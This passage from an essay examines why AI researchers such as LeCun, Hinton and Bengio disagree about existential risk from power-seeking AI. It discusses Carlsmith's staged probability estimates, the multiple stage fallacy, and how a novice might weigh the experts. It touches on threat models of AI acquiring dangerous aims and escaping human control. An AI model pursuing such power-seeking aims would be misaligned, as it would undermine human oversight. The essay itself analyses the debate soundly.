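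The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a widely read report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. He divided the argument into premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. This lets a critic see which number she disagrees with, change it and recalculate the result.

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages often misleads people. His example, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 1.6% likely. Once Trump had done the first four, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

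One source of the trouble is that people forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier ones. If training has produced dangerous aims and the safety methods have failed, then the problem was harder than many people hoped, and governments may well have missed the warning signs. Builder A might then raise her probabilities for the third and fourth steps from 0.5 each to 0.7 and 0.8, which would increase her total from 10% to 23%.

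People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 1 because they seem overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a 75% chance of the nomination meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention after that. Someone who avoids probabilities this high can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

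This is a good warning, but the arithmetic is sound when the probabilities are conditional and every stage is necessary. The same trick can also make the risk look larger. A worried person could list four things that must all go right to avoid disaster, give each a generous 80% chance, and conclude that disaster has a 59% chance. So the table helps show where people disagree, but is much less useful for settling how large the risk is.

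### Why they choose different numbers

The builders disagree partly because they expect different methods to succeed. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio argued again for AI without goals. LeCun replied, in a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that no system can do anything useful without an objective. But he agreed with Bengio that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe".

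LeCun can say this and stay calm only because he expects something else to replace language models. Bengio's worry depends less on which technology succeeds. If LeCun's planning systems replace language models, the world will be full of capable systems pursuing goals, which is what Bengio fears. Different technical forecasts therefore explain a lot of LeCun's calm but little of Bengio's alarm. They also explain part of the gap between LeCun and Hinton, who thinks language models understand what they say. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark*, Marcus was amused to see LeCun adopt Marcus's position on that question.

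The builders also disagree about the burden of proof, with Hinton treating ignorance about the risk as a reason for concern and LeCun treating it as a reason to wait. When the BBC asked Hinton in September 2026 whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, he said that 10% wasn't unreasonable, and that the lack of precedent makes the risk extremely hard to estimate, 董 reports. LeCun started from much the same ignorance in the 2019 thread, where he wrote that "we are arguing about the sex of angels" until someone has the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine.

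Ignorance alone can't justify either builder's estimate. It doesn't support 10% over 1%, and it certainly doesn't support one in 100 million. People can give numbers like that for asteroids because astronomers have counted them. LeCun's confidence has to come from his design and his trust in engineers.

That trust probably comes partly from his research culture. LeCun has complained that the field abandoned neural networks for over ten years because it preferred methods with tidy theory, despite ample evidence that neural networks worked. Someone with that experience will be impatient with toy models of coffee robots, and will prefer to build a system and fix what goes wrong. But Hinton and Bengio suffered the same neglect, so the experience can't explain why they disagree with him.

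LeCun has a cultural explanation for the other side's views, too. He told Forlini that effective altruism has made people in AI labs paranoid. She notes a newspaper report that staff at several labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because of their fears. Their distress could as easily be a result of believing in the danger as a cause of that belief. The explanation also doesn't fit Hinton, who has doubted that we could control smarter machines since at least his conversation with Bostrom in 2015, or Bengio, whose colleagues reassured him for years.

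Money and position explain less of the disagreement than either side suggests. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from restrictions on open research. "At least *one* Big Tech company", he wrote, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He has since left Meta without changing his opinion. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, so the charge that big companies invented the risk to crush their competitors doesn't fit him. His warnings bring him attention, and Bengio's bring funding to his institute, but both had plenty of attention and funding before. The charge is more plausible against the executives, though LeCun accepted that some of them are genuinely worried.

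Yudkowsky and Soares see the split as a sign that the field is immature. They say experts in mature technical fields agree about what will happen if someone builds a certain bridge or reactor. Marcus similarly thinks a poll of 1,000 physicists in 1950 would have found universal agreement that nuclear weapons were an existential threat, whereas ten leading AI researchers would give at least four different answers.

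This seems right, and it counts against confidence on both sides. If the field is too immature for LeCun to know that AI will be safe, it may also be too immature for Yudkowsky and Soares to know that superintelligence would kill everyone, as their book's title claims. They could reply that the cases differ, because an engineer who doesn't understand a reactor has a good reason not to switch it on. That is a strong argument for caution, but it gives no reason to think disaster is more likely.

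Bengio has tended to see his split with LeCun as smaller than it looks. In 2019 he told LeCun that they were both trying to say that the real problem was quite different from the Terminator films, and in 2023 he counted LeCun among the experts who think AI smarter than us could come within years. That is fair, and this common ground makes their technical conversation more productive than the insults elsewhere in the field. But they still disagree about the danger, which is what matters to everyone else. Bengio thinks companies are bringing humanity to the brink, while LeCun thinks the warnings are doing more harm than the technology.

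Of these explanations, different expectations about design and correction account for most of the disagreement, which is not about how backpropagation works. LeCun expects faults to show up while they are small and engineers to fix them, but Hinton and Bengio doubt that there will be time. The three also apply different burdens of proof, which widens the gap.

### What a novice could check

Most people can't judge these technical expectations for themselves. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts, and they give uneven results for Hinton and LeCun.

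The novice can start with their arguments. She can't check most of the premises, but Goldman thinks she may be able to tell whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections. LeCun did this better in 2019 than his critics tend to admit, when he gave Russell five replies and stayed for a long discussion. But he has written little about what his guardrails would contain, and Hinton's reasons don't yield a percentage, so a fair-minded novice might conclude that neither has justified his number.

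She could also see whether other experts agree. The median published researcher puts the risk at about 5%, below Hinton's range but proportionally much closer to it than to LeCun's figure. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 380,000 times one in 100 million. Goldman warns that followers who would agree with their leader whatever he said add no further evidence, and many people on the worried side have influenced one another. But an extraordinary amount of the agreement would have to be copied for LeCun's near-zero estimate to be typical of independent opinion.

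Credentials are the test people cite most often, but they don't help at all in choosing between Hinton and LeCun. The two won the Turing Award for the same body of work, and Hinton's Nobel Prize was also for work on neural networks.

Self-interest is slightly less likely to bias Hinton than LeCun, since Hinton is retired and LeCun has a company to promote. But LeCun held his view before he had the company.

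Hinton and LeCun have made different kinds of forecasting mistakes. Hinton was badly wrong about radiologists because he misjudged an institution. LeCun has mostly been wrong about what language models could do. In 2023 he told The Hub that it was hard enough to get the best AI system to run for an hour without crashing, so such systems wouldn't be taking over any time soon. By September 2026 Bengio was warning that AI systems could plan over days or weeks. A novice should therefore give less weight to LeCun's claims that a capability is far off, and to Hinton's predictions about how a profession or a government will respond.

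LeCun also bet in that interview that language models of the current type would disappear by June 2028, five years later, because something more controllable would replace them. If he wins, he will have correctly predicted which machines people build, but people will still have to find out whether the new ones follow instructions.
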